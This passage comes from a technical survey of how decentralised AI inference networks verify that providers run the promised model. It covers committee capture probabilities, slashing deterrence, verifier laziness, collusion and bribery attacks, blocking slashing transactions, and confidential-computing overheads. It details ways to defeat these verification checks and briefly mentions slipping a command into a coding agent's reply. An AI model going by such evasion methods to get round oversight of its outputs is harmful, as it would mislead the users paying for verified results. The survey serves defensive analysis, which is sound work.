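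That person also has to convince the network. An earlier version of the paper let a lone verifier do this with a zero-knowledge proof of the error, which would take a lot of computation for a large model. The later version still mentions such proofs, but its detailed procedure sends disputes to the larger committee, which decides by majority. The proof that honesty pays also assumes that each verifier is honest with a probability of slightly more than one half. Conviction therefore depends on an honest majority, although the paper's headline claim assumes less. Verde avoids this problem by having a referee recompute only the disputed step, but this requires machines to produce identical results down to the last bit.

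The chance that attackers win a majority of *n* seats when they hold a share *a* of the stake is

P(capture) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) · *a*^*j* · (1 − *a*)^(*n* − *j*), summed over every *j* greater than *n*/2,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* seats out of *n*. With 30% of the stake, attackers win at least four of seven seats 12.6% of the time and at least 11 of 21 seats 2.6% of the time. With 20%, the figures are 3.3% and 0.1%. With 40%, they are 29.0% and 17.4%, so larger committees help much less when attackers are close to half. The network draws a new committee for each answer. In a network with 30% attackers and seven seats, about 126 of every 1,000 committees will have a dishonest majority.

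Raising the number of votes needed to reject an answer makes it harder for attackers to get a correct answer rejected, but easier for them to get a wrong one accepted. For seven seats and attackers with 30% of the stake, the chances are as follows.

| Votes needed to reject | Attackers can reject an honest answer | Attackers can save a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.8% | 0.02% |
| 4 | 12.6% | 12.6% |
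| 5 | 2.9% | 35.3% |
| 7 | 0.02% | 91.8% |

A network can set different thresholds for different consequences. Our developer might discard an answer after a single objection and ask for another, since a false objection would do little harm. Confiscating a deposit after a single objection would be reckless, because nine out of ten committees would include at least one attacker.

Who can appeal matters as much as the threshold. The main text of VeriLLM allows only a rejected provider to appeal, while an appendix also allows verifiers to. If only the provider can appeal, honest providers are fairly safe, because attackers would have to capture both committees to convict one. With seven seats on the first committee and 21 on the second, that happens about 0.3% of the time. But a cheating provider whose answer passed has no reason to appeal, so a captured committee's approval stands, and false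 answers get through 12.6% of the time. If any verifier can appeal, one honest member is enough to send the case to the larger committee, and false answers get through less than 3% of the time.

### What breaks the calculation

These percentages are based on a known amount of attacker-controlled stake and an independent draw for every seat, but neither is safe to assume.

When stake is concentrated, a few people can push *a* past one half. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, studied all 64 active subnets of Bittensor, a blockchain network whose subnets are separate markets for AI services. In more than half of them, fewer than 1% of wallets could together control 51% of the stake. In the median subnet, the richest 1% held 90%. Many of the wallets belong to the machines that provide services, which don't vote on quality, so the share among validators is more informative. The richest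 1% of validators held a median of 66%. The data end in February 2025, just before Bittensor changed how it values subnets. Both researchers work at FLock.io, another decentralised AI project.

Blockchains other than Bittensor have this problem too. *How Does Stake Distribution Influence Consensus?* (2023) examined ten prominent blockchains and found voting weight concentrated among few validators. It proposes making weight proportional to the square root of stake, and Lui and Sun propose a cap. Under either remedy, people can gain weight by splitting their stake across accounts. With the square-root rule, 100 tokens carry a weight of 10 in one account but 100 when spread over 100 accounts, which brings back the Sybil attack unless identities are expensive too.

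An attacker can also concentrate stake in the group from which a committee is drawn, even if the whole network looks balanced. VeriLLM groups nodes by the block of layers they declare they serve. Suppose 180 honest nodes are spread evenly over ten groups and an attacker adds 20 nodes, a tenth of the new total, all to one group. The attacker then has 20 of that group's 38 nodes. Verifiers in the other groups would not notice a false result from this group, because they start from its output.

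Shared ownership hides the true value of *a*. If two holders with 20% each are the same firm, the chance of capturing seven seats is 29.0% instead of 3.3%. Delegation further obscures ownership. On Bittensor, people can delegate tokens to a validator in return for part of its earnings, so a validator can vote with more tokens than it owns.

An attacker with no stake can control the verdict by bribing four members of a seven-seat committee after the draw. Sealed votes offer little protection, because a verifier can prove how it voted by privately giving the briber its vote and salt, which the briber can check against the published hash.

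Honest verifiers can also fail together. Jimenez and colleagues require every node to use the same version of the same software so that results match exactly. If that version has a bug, all the nodes make the same mistake, and they would outvote a provider that had fixed it. If such a common-mode failure affects 1% of answers, the error rate can't fall below 1%, however large the committee is. Using varied software would make shared bugs less likely, but it would also require a wider tolerance for numerical differences.

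The tolerance itself can cause correlated errors. Wang and colleagues report that, at their chosen thresholds, the comparison catches 99.85% of attacks and wrongly flags 1.9% of honest runs. If seven verifiers made such errors independently, a majority would wrongly flag an honest run about four times in a million. But if the provider's unusual GPU causes the discrepancy, all seven will see it, and the rate of false convictions could stay close to 1.9%.

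### Agreement on what an answer is worth

VeriLLM's verifiers check answers against their own copy of the model, while other networks use the majority as the standard. *Trust, but Verify* (Yuan, Snewin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method of this kind for Gaia, a network of privately run models. Several of the team work for Gaia or Eigen Labs. Validators put the same questions to all the nodes that should be running one model, convert the answers into points that represent their meaning, and flag any node whose points lie far from the others. In tests with three models, the average distance between two models' answers was 32 to 65 times the largest scatter within one model. The tests did not include a quantised copy. The method also works only if most nodes are honest, because if most of them switched to a smaller model, the honest nodes would be the outliers.

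Bittensor's voting system moves further from checking a computation. Its validators score how useful each provider's work is, and Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* describes this value as subjective, in contrast to measurable services such as data storage. The system takes the highest score that validators with at least half the stake support, and cuts any higher score down to it. Suppose validators with 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake give a provider 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9. Only 25% of the stake supports a score of 0.9, but 65% supports 0.6, so the system reduces the 0.9 to 0.6. The provider's stake-weighted total is then

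0.40 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.565.

Validators whose scores stay close to the consensus earn more, and those who overrate their friends lose income. This limits favouritism as long as honest validators hold most of the stake, but it works less well when honest validators disagree. In Bittensor's simulations, an honest group with 60% of the stake had to supply 60% of the useful work to keep its share when scores didn't vary, but 73% when they varied widely.

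The committee's score doesn't show which model ran. If a provider sells Llama 3.1 405B but serves the 70-billion-weight model, and the validators like its answers equally well, even an honest, unanimous committee will give the provider full marks. A provider that runs the right model can also score badly if the validators prefer another model's style. That may be acceptable to a customer who only wants good answers, but not to our developer, who is paying for a particular model.

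Validators may agree without even looking at the answers. According to Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, many large validators used to wait for the others' scores to become public, calculate the stake-weighted median and submit that. This brought them closer to the consensus than any honest validator, so they earned more per token staked while doing no evaluation. Bittensor now lets subnets keep scores encrypted for a set period, so that copiers have only old scores to submit. This works only if providers' performance changes in the meantime. Our developer wants a provider that serves one fixed model equally well every day, but yesterday's scores for such a provider are still accurate today and worth copying. VeriLLM's sampled activations avoid this problem because they change with every prompt.

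Some subnets add their own test of which model ran. On subnet 53, engy publishes a Merkle root of each model's weights and requires a TOPLOC fingerprint with every response. It is also introducing random audits that recompute some of the matrix multiplications. Chutes, another inference service on Bittensor, has chosen trusted hardware instead. Agar reports in *Please excuse our absence from Proof of Talk in Paris* that Chutes has moved all its active models into TEEs and had to offer fewer models to do so.

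## How much stake deters cheating

A committee's verdict deters a provider only if the provider expects to lose more by cheating than it gains. That depends on how often the network checks answers, how large the deposit is and how much of it the network confiscates.

### The one-round condition

Suppose the host that sells our developer Llama 3.1 405B has deposited a stake *S*. At the end of each settlement round, the network pays rewards and applies penalties. An honest host earns a reward *R* per round. A host that secretly runs the 70-billion-weight model earns *R* + *G*, where *G* is the computing cost it saves. But with probability *c* an audit catches it, and the network slashes a fraction *α* of its stake. Its expected earnings are then *R* + *G* − *cαS*, so cheating doesn't pay if

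*cαS* ≥ *G*.

With an audit probability of 1% and a slash of 20%, the expected penalty for cheating is 0.2% of the stake. To deter cheating that gains $100 per round, the stake has to be at least $100 / 0.002 = $50,000.

Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, describe this as the usual security test for such services, though designers often leave it implicit. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* studies networks built on restaking, in which people who have already staked money to secure the Ethereum blockchain pledge the same money to other services. The reward *R* drops out of the condition because the network pays on delivery, before any audit, so even a provider caught cheating keeps its fee.

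In *EigenAI*, Ribeiro Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) use a slightly different condition for Eigen Labs' own service. They assume that a provider gets nothing from a cheat that an audit catches, which lowers the required stake in the example to $49,500. They conclude that cheating loses money at any reasonable audit probability, but they give no figures for the audit rate or the slashed fraction, which they leave to the network's governance. In some of the planned audits, called "light" audits, a few verifiers repeat the work but cannot slash anybody, so a dishonest provider loses nothing unless someone follows up with a formal challenge.

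### When the same stake backs many rounds

The one-round condition assumes that the full stake is in place in every round. Under partial slashing, each conviction reduces the stake and therefore the next penalty, while the saving from the cheaper model stays the same. If our host cheats in every round, its expected stake after *t* rounds is *S*(1 − *cα*)^*t*. A stake of $50,000 falls to about $40,900 after 100 rounds. The expected penalty is then about $82 per round, while the host still saves $100 per round by cheating.

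To add up the rounds, Shang and colleagues multiply each round's earnings by a discount factor *δ* for every round of delay. The total gain from cheating forever is

*G* + *δG* + *δ*²*G* + … = *G* / (1 − *δ*),

and the total expected penalty is

*cαS* / (1 − *δ*(1 − *cα*)).

Setting the penalty to at least the gain and rearranging gives

*cαS* ≥ *G* · (1 + *δcα* / (1 − *δ*)).

The factor in brackets corrects the one-round condition. With *δ* = 0.95, *c* = 0.01 and *α* = 0.2, it is 1 + 0.0019 / 0.05 = 1.038, which raises the required stake from $50,000 to $51,900.

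The correction grows quickly as *δ* approaches 1. *δ* mostly reflects the chance that the provider will still be in the network after another round, and the researchers assume a round lasts one day. From withdrawals on EigenLayer, the main restaking system, they estimate that 0.5% to 1.5% of operators leave each day. They add a small daily cost for locked capital and use values of *δ* between 0.92 and 0.98. But their daily rates combine to give a *δ* between 0.985 and 0.995. At those values the correction is 13% to 40%, and the example needs a stake of about $56,600 to $69,900.

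Full slashing removes the problem, since a convicted provider has no stake left and loses all its future income. Expelling providers whose stake falls below a minimum helps much less in this model, because the stake falls that low only after 9 to 44 convictions, which take at least 1,000 rounds, or nearly three years.

Shang and colleagues estimate how much more a provider could earn by always cheating than by staying honest. They put the extra profit at 5.4% to 8.2% on EigenAI, 2.6% to 3.9% on VeriLLM and 1.5% to 2.5% on Sertn, a service from the firm Inference Labs. These estimates look too high. For a provider with exactly the one-round minimum stake, their formula for the extra profit is equivalent to

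*δcα* / (1 − *δ* + *δcα*) · *G*/*R*.

For Sertn, they assume an audit probability of 0.5%, a slash of 10% and a saving of 15% to 25% of the reward. With these values, the formula gives 0.14% to 0.24%, about a tenth of the published range. They also say they took the settings for EigenAI and VeriLLM from those projects' papers, but the EigenAI paper gives no such settings, and Wang and colleagues have verifiers check every VeriLLM job.

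The extra profit also exists only if the stake is close to the minimum. The researchers calculate that a stake of about 130 times the reward per round would be enough for settings like EigenAI's, and they report that EigenLayer operators hold 1,000 to 10,000 times the reward. On those figures, the existing services pass even the stricter test. The result matters more for a network that sets its deposit as low as possible to attract small providers.

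A larger uncertainty is what counts as one round. Suppose our host answers 10,000 prompts a day and saves one cent on each, which again makes $100. If the network audits 1% of answers, it checks about 100 a day and almost certainly catches the host on the first day. Even if it treats the whole day's cheating as one offence and slashes 20% of the stake only once, a stake of about $500 is enough to deter it. The $50,000 figure applies if a single audit decision covers the whole day, or if the whole gain comes from one answer.

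### Penalties that depend on the provider's record

Shang and colleagues propose to replace the fixed audit rate and slash with ones that depend on a provider's history. Each provider has a suspicion score, a running average of warning signs such as unusual output, changes in response time and disagreement with other providers on the same prompt. With their suggested settings, the audit probability is 1% for a provider with a score of zero and 6% for one with a score of 0.1. The slashed fraction rises from 20% towards 50% as evidence of cheating builds up. A provider that leaves the network gets its stake back gradually over 200 rounds, and the network can still slash whatever it hasn't yet returned.

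This works only if the suspicion score rises when a provider cheats. To test that, the researchers measured the warning signs for nine pairs of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, each pairing a promised model with a cheaper substitute. In every pair, occasional cheating produced a disproportionately strong signal. For example, when a 4-bit copy replaced the 1.5-billion-weight model on a tenth of the answers, their fitted curve gives about 15% of the signal from replacing every answer. Substitutes that saved more money were also easier to notice. However, the prompts came from templates, and nobody had tuned the substitutes to avoid suspicion. If a substitute matched the promised model on every warning sign, the network would audit only at its basic rate.

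In simulations with a starting slash of 20%, cheating at the most profitable constant rate still earned about 2.9% more than honesty. Raising the starting slash to 30% eliminated this advantage. For settings like EigenAI's, the researchers calculate that the scheme needs 7% less stake than fixed rules at *δ* = 0.95, and 43% less at *δ* = 0.995.

The proof assumes that verifiers are honest and audits are always correct. It covers only providers that cheat at a steady rate above a chosen floor, 10% in the suggested settings, so it does not apply to one that falsifies 1% of its answers. After one detected cheat, the rule for updating a provider's reputation sets the probability that the provider is a cheat to 1, and passing later audits never lowers it. An honest provider falsely convicted once would therefore face the maximum slash at every later conviction.

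### Gains from outside the network

All these calculations assume that a dishonest provider only wants to save computing costs. Yao and colleagues distinguish this from targeted cheating, in which the provider manipulates the computation to get a particular answer. Targeted cheating can cost more than honest work, so it makes sense only if that answer is worth something to the provider.

A falsified answer could be worth a great deal in some of the uses that these networks advertise. Ribeiro Alves and colleagues suggest EigenAI for settling prediction markets and insurance claims, and for bots that trade or manage funds. If one falsified answer is worth $1 million, the audit probability is 1%, and a caught cheater loses 20% of its stake, then deterring cheating requires a stake of $1 million / (0.01 × 0.2) = $500 million.

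| Audit probability | Fraction slashed | Stake to deter a $100 gain | Stake to deter a $1 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | $50,000 | $500 million |
| 1% | 100% | $10,000 | $100 million |
| 10% | 20% | $5,000 | $50 million |
| 100% | 20% | $500 | $5 million |
| 100% | 100% | $100 | $1 million |

The last row is a minimum, because a provider can't lose more than it has deposited. If it can falsify several answers before the first penalty arrives, the stake has to cover their combined value. Restaking makes it harder to judge whether a stake is large enough, since the same deposit may also back other services that the provider could cheat at the same time.

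On the other hand, valuable answers attract more checking. A trader who loses $1 million to a false ruling has a strong reason to pay for a re-execution, and EigenAI lets anyone challenge an answer during the challenge window. The audit probability for that answer might then be close to 100%, in which case a stake of $5 million would be enough. But the victim has to suspect the answer before the window closes. People who lose money in a disputed ruling usually look for someone to blame, whereas the owner of a trading bot may attribute a bad trade to the model's poor judgement.

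Ribeiro Alves and colleagues also suggest that EigenAI might one day let users pay for more audits. A customer who can estimate what an answer is worth could then buy protection in proportion to that value. Our developer may not be able to estimate it, because an attacker's potential gain from slipping a command into a coding agent's reply doesn't depend on the price of the inference.

### Why verifiers stop checking

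A network can't simply choose its audit probability, because checking answers costs verifiers money. If almost every answer is honest, a verifier can approve everything without running the model and almost always be right. *It Takes Two* (2024) traces this problem, called the verifier's dilemma, to 2015 work by Luu and colleagues.

Suppose checking an answer costs *K*, a verifier earns a bounty *B* for each false answer it exposes, and a fraction *f* of answers are false. Checking pays only if *fB* > *K*. If checking costs one cent and the bounty is $1, verifiers have no reason to check when fewer than one answer in a hundred is false, and once they stop, the provider can safely cheat again. *opML* (2024) analyses a simple game of this kind and finds no stable outcome in which the provider is always honest. At equilibrium, the provider cheats at random, at a rate proportional to the cost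 of checking, and the verifier checks at random.

Other models give similar results. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), which is about checking training rather than inference, proves that if cheating is rare enough, a verifier does best to report "Success" without checking. The same is true however common cheating is if exposing a cheat pays no more than approving an honest result. In *A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* (2025), a challenge is worthwhile only if the bond at risk exceeds the challenge's cost divided by the probability of an error. The bond needed to motivate verifiers therefore grows as providers are deterred from cheating. If one answer in 10,000 is wrong and a challenge costs five cents, the bond has to be more than $500.

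One remedy is for the network to plant deliberately false answers in the verifiers' work and fine anyone who approves them. If 1% of the answers are planted and a check costs one cent, a fine of more than $1 makes checking worthwhile even when every real provider is honest. The planted answers have to look like real ones, because a verifier could spot nonsense, or the work of a much weaker model, without running the agreed model. Answers from an 8-bit copy would be a better test, but they are so close to the tolerance that honest verifiers would sometimes approve them and pay the fine.

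VeriLLM instead relies on making its verifiers reveal a sample of their activations. If 10% of a lazy verifier's values are wrong, 66 samples will miss all of them less than 0.1% of the time. In a test by Wang and colleagues, cutting the share of values sampled from 1% to 0.2% raised the rate of missed errors from under 0.01% to 1.6%. A verifier that guesses will therefore almost certainly be caught, but one that runs a quantised copy of the model to save money might not be, because more of its values would fall within the tolerance.

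VeriLLM also gives inference and verification jobs the same format, so that nodes can't tell which jobs they could safely skimp on. This protection seems weak for nodes that hold the model's first layers, because they receive the text itself and can easily recognise a prompt followed by a finished answer.

### Proof of Sampling

Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Proof of Sampling*, propose paying checkers to submit their own outputs instead of verdicts on the provider's. Both work at Hyperbolic Labs, which develops decentralised AI services. Their network picks a provider at random, and the provider answers without knowing whether anyone will check. With probability *c*, the network then picks one or more validators, which run the model themselves and submit their outputs without seeing the provider's. If all the outputs match, everyone earns a reward. If not, an arbitration process decides which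 nodes were dishonest, and those nodes pay a penalty. A validator that submits a guess will disagree with an honest provider, so it loses money by guessing even if nobody else ever cheats.

Let *K* be the cost of running the model, *R* the reward, *L* the penalty and *a* the share of nodes that the dishonest provider controls. With one validator per check, Zhang and Wang show that honesty is everyone's best strategy if

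*c* > *K* / ((1 − *a*)(*R* + *L*)).

An audit probability of 1.1% is enough to deter cheating if running the model costs one cent, the reward is 1.2 cents, the penalty is $1, and the cheater controls 10% of the nodes.

This bound assumes that an undetected cheat earns only the normal reward. If a false answer brings in an extra *V* from outside the network, their more general theorem gives

*c* > (*K* + *V*) / ((1 − *a*)(*R* + *L* + *V*)).

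With the same numbers and an outside gain of 50 cents, the network has to check 37% of answers to deter cheating. If the gain is above about $9, even checking every answer isn't enough, because one check in ten goes to a node that the cheat controls.

Zhang and Wang also assume that two nodes that aren't colluding give matching outputs only if both are honest. Their design weakens this assumption by making every machine compute exactly the same result from the same model and seed. If many nodes separately decide to save money by using the same popular 8-bit copy of the model, their outputs will match, and they will all collect their rewards without triggering arbitration.

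### When honest providers lose their stake

Raising the stake also raises the cost of a mistaken verdict. If an audit wrongly convicts an honest provider with probability *ε*, the provider's expected loss per round is *ε* · *cαS*. If the network sets the stake just high enough to deter cheating that would gain *G*, then *cαS* = *G*, and the expected loss is *εG*, whatever the audit rate and the slashed fraction.

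At VeriLLM's reported false-positive rate of 1.9%, a stake that deters a $100 gain costs an honest provider an average of $1.90 per round, and one that deters a $1 million gain costs $19,000. Under Yao and colleagues' conditions, honest work is worthwhile only if the reward covers the computing cost plus the expected loss from false convictions. A network that protects very valuable answers therefore has to charge very high fees or convict very few honest providers.

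Mistakes also weaken deterrence a little, because honesty no longer guarantees safety. If audits miss a fraction *m* of cheating, the condition becomes

*cαS*(1 − *m* − *ε*) ≥ *G*.

VeriLLM's reported error rates raise the example stake from $50,000 to about $51,000, a change similar in size to the repeated-game correction at *δ* = 0.95.

Averages understate the problem for some providers. In the example, each conviction takes $10,000 at once, and a host with an unusual GPU may be convicted several times. Shang and colleagues therefore reject the simplest fix for partial slashing, which is to confiscate the whole stake. Doing so made every kind of cheating they simulated heavily unprofitable, but one false conviction would ruin an honest provider.

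Ribeiro Alves and colleagues say that EigenAI never penalises honest operators, because identical GPUs running identical software produce identical bytes. All 10,000 of their test runs matched, though the true mismatch rate could still be up to about 0.03%. They also found in testing that faulty memory could change the results, and they now require error-correcting memory. An honest operator whose hardware fails in some other way could still lose stake.

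### Slashing that comes too late

A provider that expects to be convicted of cheating will try to withdraw its stake first. VeriLLM holds a departing node's stake for a fixed period that must be longer than the slowest dispute. Shang and colleagues propose releasing the stake gradually over 200 rounds, which protects less as time passes because only half of the stake is left to slash after 100 rounds. Neither rule recovers money that the provider made elsewhere, such as by using a false ruling to win a bet.

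Chung and Liu-Zhang (2026), in *Too Late to Slash*, describe a more basic weakness. Chung works at LayerZero Labs, a blockchain company. The paper covers the validators that run a blockchain rather than inference, but inference networks rely on such blockchains to hold and confiscate stake. A slashing penalty is a transaction that takes effect only when validators include it in a finalised block, so offenders who control that process can leave the penalty out.

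Chung and Liu-Zhang construct a way for such a group to form despite slashing. The textbook view is that slashing prevents this, because a validator has to break the rules before it can find out whether others will join. In their construction, validators first register their willingness to attack in a public program on the blockchain, which breaks no rule. If too few have registered by the deadline, the program calls off the attack and nobody loses anything. If enough have, they finalise two conflicting versions of the blockchain so that they can spend the same money twice, block every transaction that would slash them, and then withdraw their full stakes.

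Chung and Liu-Zhang prove that no rational validator can do better by departing from this plan if the others follow it. This holds for any positive gain, however small compared with the stake. Rewards for informers don't necessarily prevent the attack, because members can post deposits that they forfeit if anyone in the group is slashed.

The construction is idealised. The attackers need enough power both to finalise conflicting blocks and to censor transactions, which is more than they would need to break the blockchain's consistency alone. The model has no transaction fees, and it ignores the attackers' own losses from the likely fall in the staked currency's price after a successful attack.

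A single dishonest host could not do any of this. The danger is greater for an inference network on a small blockchain, where a few firms may run both the validators and the inference nodes. Such a group could falsify valuable answers and block its own penalties. EigenAI's stake sits on Ethereum, where assembling a large enough group would be far harder. As a last resort, Ribeiro Alves and colleagues suggest that stakeholders could agree to move to a new version of the blockchain in which the offenders lose their money. Chung and Liu-Zhang likewise think that authority from outside the protocol may be the only effective remedy after such an attack. Such a remedy depends on people noticing the fraud and agreeing who was guilty, and it can't undo a payment already made because of a false answer.

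## Delay and running cost

Because a late penalty can't undo a payment, the speed of a check matters as well as its reliability. Comparisons of speed often mix four quantities:

- Time to first token is the delay between sending a prompt and seeing the first token of the answer. Most of it is prefill.
- Time per token is the average gap between later tokens.
- Loss of throughput is the fall in the number of tokens per second that a server produces for all its customers together.
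- Time to finality is the delay between sending the prompt and the point after which nobody can overturn the answer.

An answer of *T* tokens is complete after

*t*first + (*T* − 1) · *t*token,

and finality can come much later. In *opML*, an answer becomes final when the challenge period ends, whether or not anyone has rerun it, so a final answer can still be wrong.

### What trusted hardware costs

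The GPU throughput losses below are all percentages of the unprotected speed. If protection slows a server from 100 tokens per second to 75, the loss is 25%. Some papers instead report how much faster the unprotected server is, which in this example is 33%.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) measured Llama 2 on Intel processors and on an H100 GPU. The team is at ETH Zurich and had support from Intel. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), who all work for Anonym, part of Mozilla, rented an H100 from Google Cloud for *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. They left Secure Boot off, so they did not test a fully secured machine. They report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, but these are percentages of the slower figure. The actual losses, as percentages of the faster figure, are 15.0% and 17.5%.

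Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) tested the newer H200 in *ENCLAVEX*. Some of them work for Scontain, whose confidential-computing software the system uses. They report throughput penalties of 35% to 63%, which match their time-per-token results only if they too divided by the slower throughput. Divided by the faster throughput, the losses would be 26% to 39%. Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested the still newer B200 in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They work for Confidential.ai, which sells inference on trusted hardware.

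| Study | Chip | Model and load | Baseline | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | Intel CPU with SGX | Llama 2 on one processor | Same machine, no virtual machine or TEE | 5% to 6% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | Intel CPU with TDX | Llama 2 on one processor | Same machine, no virtual machine or TEE | 6% to 11% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 with an AMD CPU | Llama 2 7B, various batch and prompt sizes | Similar rented machine, protection off | 4% to 8% of throughput |
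| Wang, Waqas and Smith | H100 with TDX | Mistral-7B at 10 requests per second; Qwen3-30B-A3B at 5 | Same machine type, protection off | 15.0% and 17.5% of throughput; first token 22% and 28% later |
| Schambach and colleagues | H200 with TDX | 8-bit Llama 3.1 8B, 1 to 64 requests together | Ordinary virtual machine, GPU protection off | About 26% to 39% of throughput; first token 11% to 38% later |
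| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 with TDX | Qwen3-8B, 16 to 64 requests together, standard software | Same machine, protection off | 34% to 39% of throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 with TDX | Qwen2.5-72B, 1 to 32 requests together, modified software | Same machine, protection off | Under 1% of throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s with TDX | MiniMax-M2.7, 32 requests together, modified software | Same machine, protection off | About 3% of throughput |

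### Why the penalties run from 1% to 40%

Much of the difference comes from batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. The CPU has to submit each piece of work to the GPU, and Asad and Grunseid found that protection raises the cost of one submission from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. One version of the serving engine vLLM made about 185 submissions per decoding step, so each step took

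185 × 12.25 microseconds ≈ 2.3 milliseconds

longer. With eight requests in the batch, a step normally took 4.5 milliseconds, and throughput fell by a third. A larger batch takes longer to process but pays the same 2.3 milliseconds, and the authors expect the overhead to fall towards 15% of the step at the batch sizes of a busy service.

The operator can also record a sequence of GPU operations and submit them together. In a synthetic test, this reduced the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

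Data transfers between CPU and GPU cause a separate slowdown. Serving software normally copies finished tokens back to the CPU while the GPU starts the next step. Under protection, the GPU had to wait for the encrypted copy to finish, so it was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%. Larger batches didn't help. Qwen3-8B lost 34% of its throughput with 16 requests and 39% with 64. Asad and Grunseid then moved the copying to a separate thread, which cut the time per token on one GPU from 8.7 milliseconds to 5.6, about the unprotected speed. Their reported loss of under 1% comes from a model nine times larger, whose longer steps would hide a small delay better. Even that model lost 6.5% with one combination of prompt and answer lengths.

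Models that need several GPUs slow down further because the GPUs exchange intermediate results over fast links called NVLink. The B200 encrypts this traffic, which reduces the links' bandwidth by 10% to 18%. The exchange slows prefill, when the model processes the prompt, the most, so the loss is larger for short answers. With eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14% of its throughput on 256-token answers but 1% on 2,048-token answers. Using four GPUs instead of eight roughly halved the standard 3% loss and kept 94% of the speed.

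Our developer can't assume the same 3% for Llama 3.1 405B, because none of these studies tested a model like it. Llama uses all 405 billion of its weights for each token, whereas MiniMax-M2.7 uses only 6 billion of its 229 billion.

Overhead on CPUs also depends on configuration. When Chrapek and colleagues spread the model over two processors, TDX's overhead rose to between 12% and 24%, and SGX's to as much as 230%. The link between the processors encrypts its traffic, and the TEE software often placed data in the wrong processor's memory. One memory setting raised the overhead from about 5% to 42% until the team switched it off.

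At some loads, the performance loss can also be much larger than the average. In tests by Wang, Waqas and Smith, the protected server reached its limit with about 32 requests to the larger model in progress, while the unprotected one could still take more. At that load, the median wait for the first token was about seven times as long with protection. With 40 or 50 requests, when both servers were full, the wait was only about 10% longer with protection. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15% to 25% more capacity.

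The choice between CPU and GPU usually matters more than any of this. In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, Li, Ma and Yan (2026) ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at 1.98 tokens per second on a small TDX machine and 72.45 on an H20 GPU in confidential mode, so a 1,000-token answer would take more than eight minutes on the CPU and about 14 seconds on the GPU. CPUs can still be cheaper for light loads. Chrapek and colleagues calculated that, for Llama 2 7B with small batches, a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token as a TDX processor, but the CPU's cost advantage was gone by a batch size of 128.

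### The cost of a quote

The running-speed benchmarks leave out attestation, which a client usually needs once per session. Schambach and colleagues measured 1.16 seconds to produce and check evidence for a TDX machine and its H200 together. A remote customer would probably wait longer, because the test ran both sides on one host where Intel's certificates were already stored. It also skipped the check of Intel's signature because the hardware was pre-production.

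Amazon's Nitro is much faster to check. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) reports that in 95% of cases, verification took at most 4.8 milliseconds and setting up the encrypted session took at most another 4.0.

If a client sends 100 prompts in a session, a single 1.16-second attestation adds an average of about 12 milliseconds per prompt. A client that demands a new quote for every prompt waits the full 1.16 seconds each time. Other parts of a protected service also add time. In the system built by Li and colleagues, a remote request took 0.23 to 0.27 seconds longer than running the model directly inside the same TEE. Restarting the machine and loading the 8-billion-weight model took about three minutes, which matters to a host that starts servers on demand.

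### Replication, audits and challenge windows

A peer network can have several peers compute every answer before the user sees it. Yao and colleagues estimate that this takes two to three times as much computation as a single run. The peers work in parallel, so the user waits for the slowest one and then for the vote.

Verifiers can instead process the provider's finished answer in one pass, which reduces delay more than it reduces computation. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that this is three to ten times faster than generating new text, while *DiFR* gives a range of three to five times. Wang and colleagues report that checking took 3.5% of a 1.37-second request in one VeriLLM test.

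Random audits let the user have the answer at once, and the network reruns only a sample. Auditing 1% of answers adds at most about 1% to the computing. *IMMACULATE* (2026) points out that the number of audits needed to catch a provider depends on how often it cheats, whatever the total traffic. Suppose a provider falsifies 10% of its answers, and an audit of a false answer has only a 1% chance of exposing it. For a 95% chance of catching the provider, the auditor needs

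*N* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 3,000

audits, a negligible cost for a service with millions of requests a day. But these audits don't tell our developer whether a particular answer is genuine. An answer that nobody audits is final on delivery, because nobody will look at it again.

With a challenge window, the user also gets the answer at once, but anyone can dispute it until the window closes. Making results repeatable enough for this adds little running time. Ribeiro Alves and colleagues report a 1.8% slowdown for EigenAI, and Yao and colleagues report 0.3%. These figures leave out the work of rerunning answers to look for errors. If nobody does that work, the window adds delay without catching errors.

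A dispute itself takes fairly little computation. In tests by Yao and colleagues, finding the faulty operation took 11 to 13 steps, and the challenger did 0.39 to 1.24 times as much computation as one pass through the model requires. The tests left out network delays. In a 1,000-token answer, the parties would first have to find the faulty token, which takes about ten more steps if each step halves the range.

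The window is usually far longer than this work requires. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (Chan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) and *Fortytwo* (2025) both give seven days as typical. Chan and colleagues work for DGrid AI, which promotes a faster alternative. *EigenAI* doesn't state how long its window is.

*AGNT2* (2026), a design for a blockchain used by AI agents, sets a window of only one hour for one kind of dispute and four hours for another. The one-hour window allows up to five minutes to fetch the data, one to rerun the work, one to prepare the proof and five to record it. The remaining 48 minutes allow for outages. The design reruns simple transactions, but a verifier can check a language model's answer in seconds, so an hour might be enough for those answers too.

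### A 1,000-token answer

Suppose our developer sends a 500-token prompt and gets a 1,000-token answer. All the speeds here are assumptions, chosen for easy arithmetic:

- The server reads 1,000 tokens per second and writes 50, so the first token appears after 0.5 seconds and the answer is complete after 20.5.
- A well-tuned TEE loses 3% of its speed and a badly tuned one 35%, and a new quote takes 1.2 seconds.
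- When three peers each generate the answer, the slowest takes 10% longer than normal.
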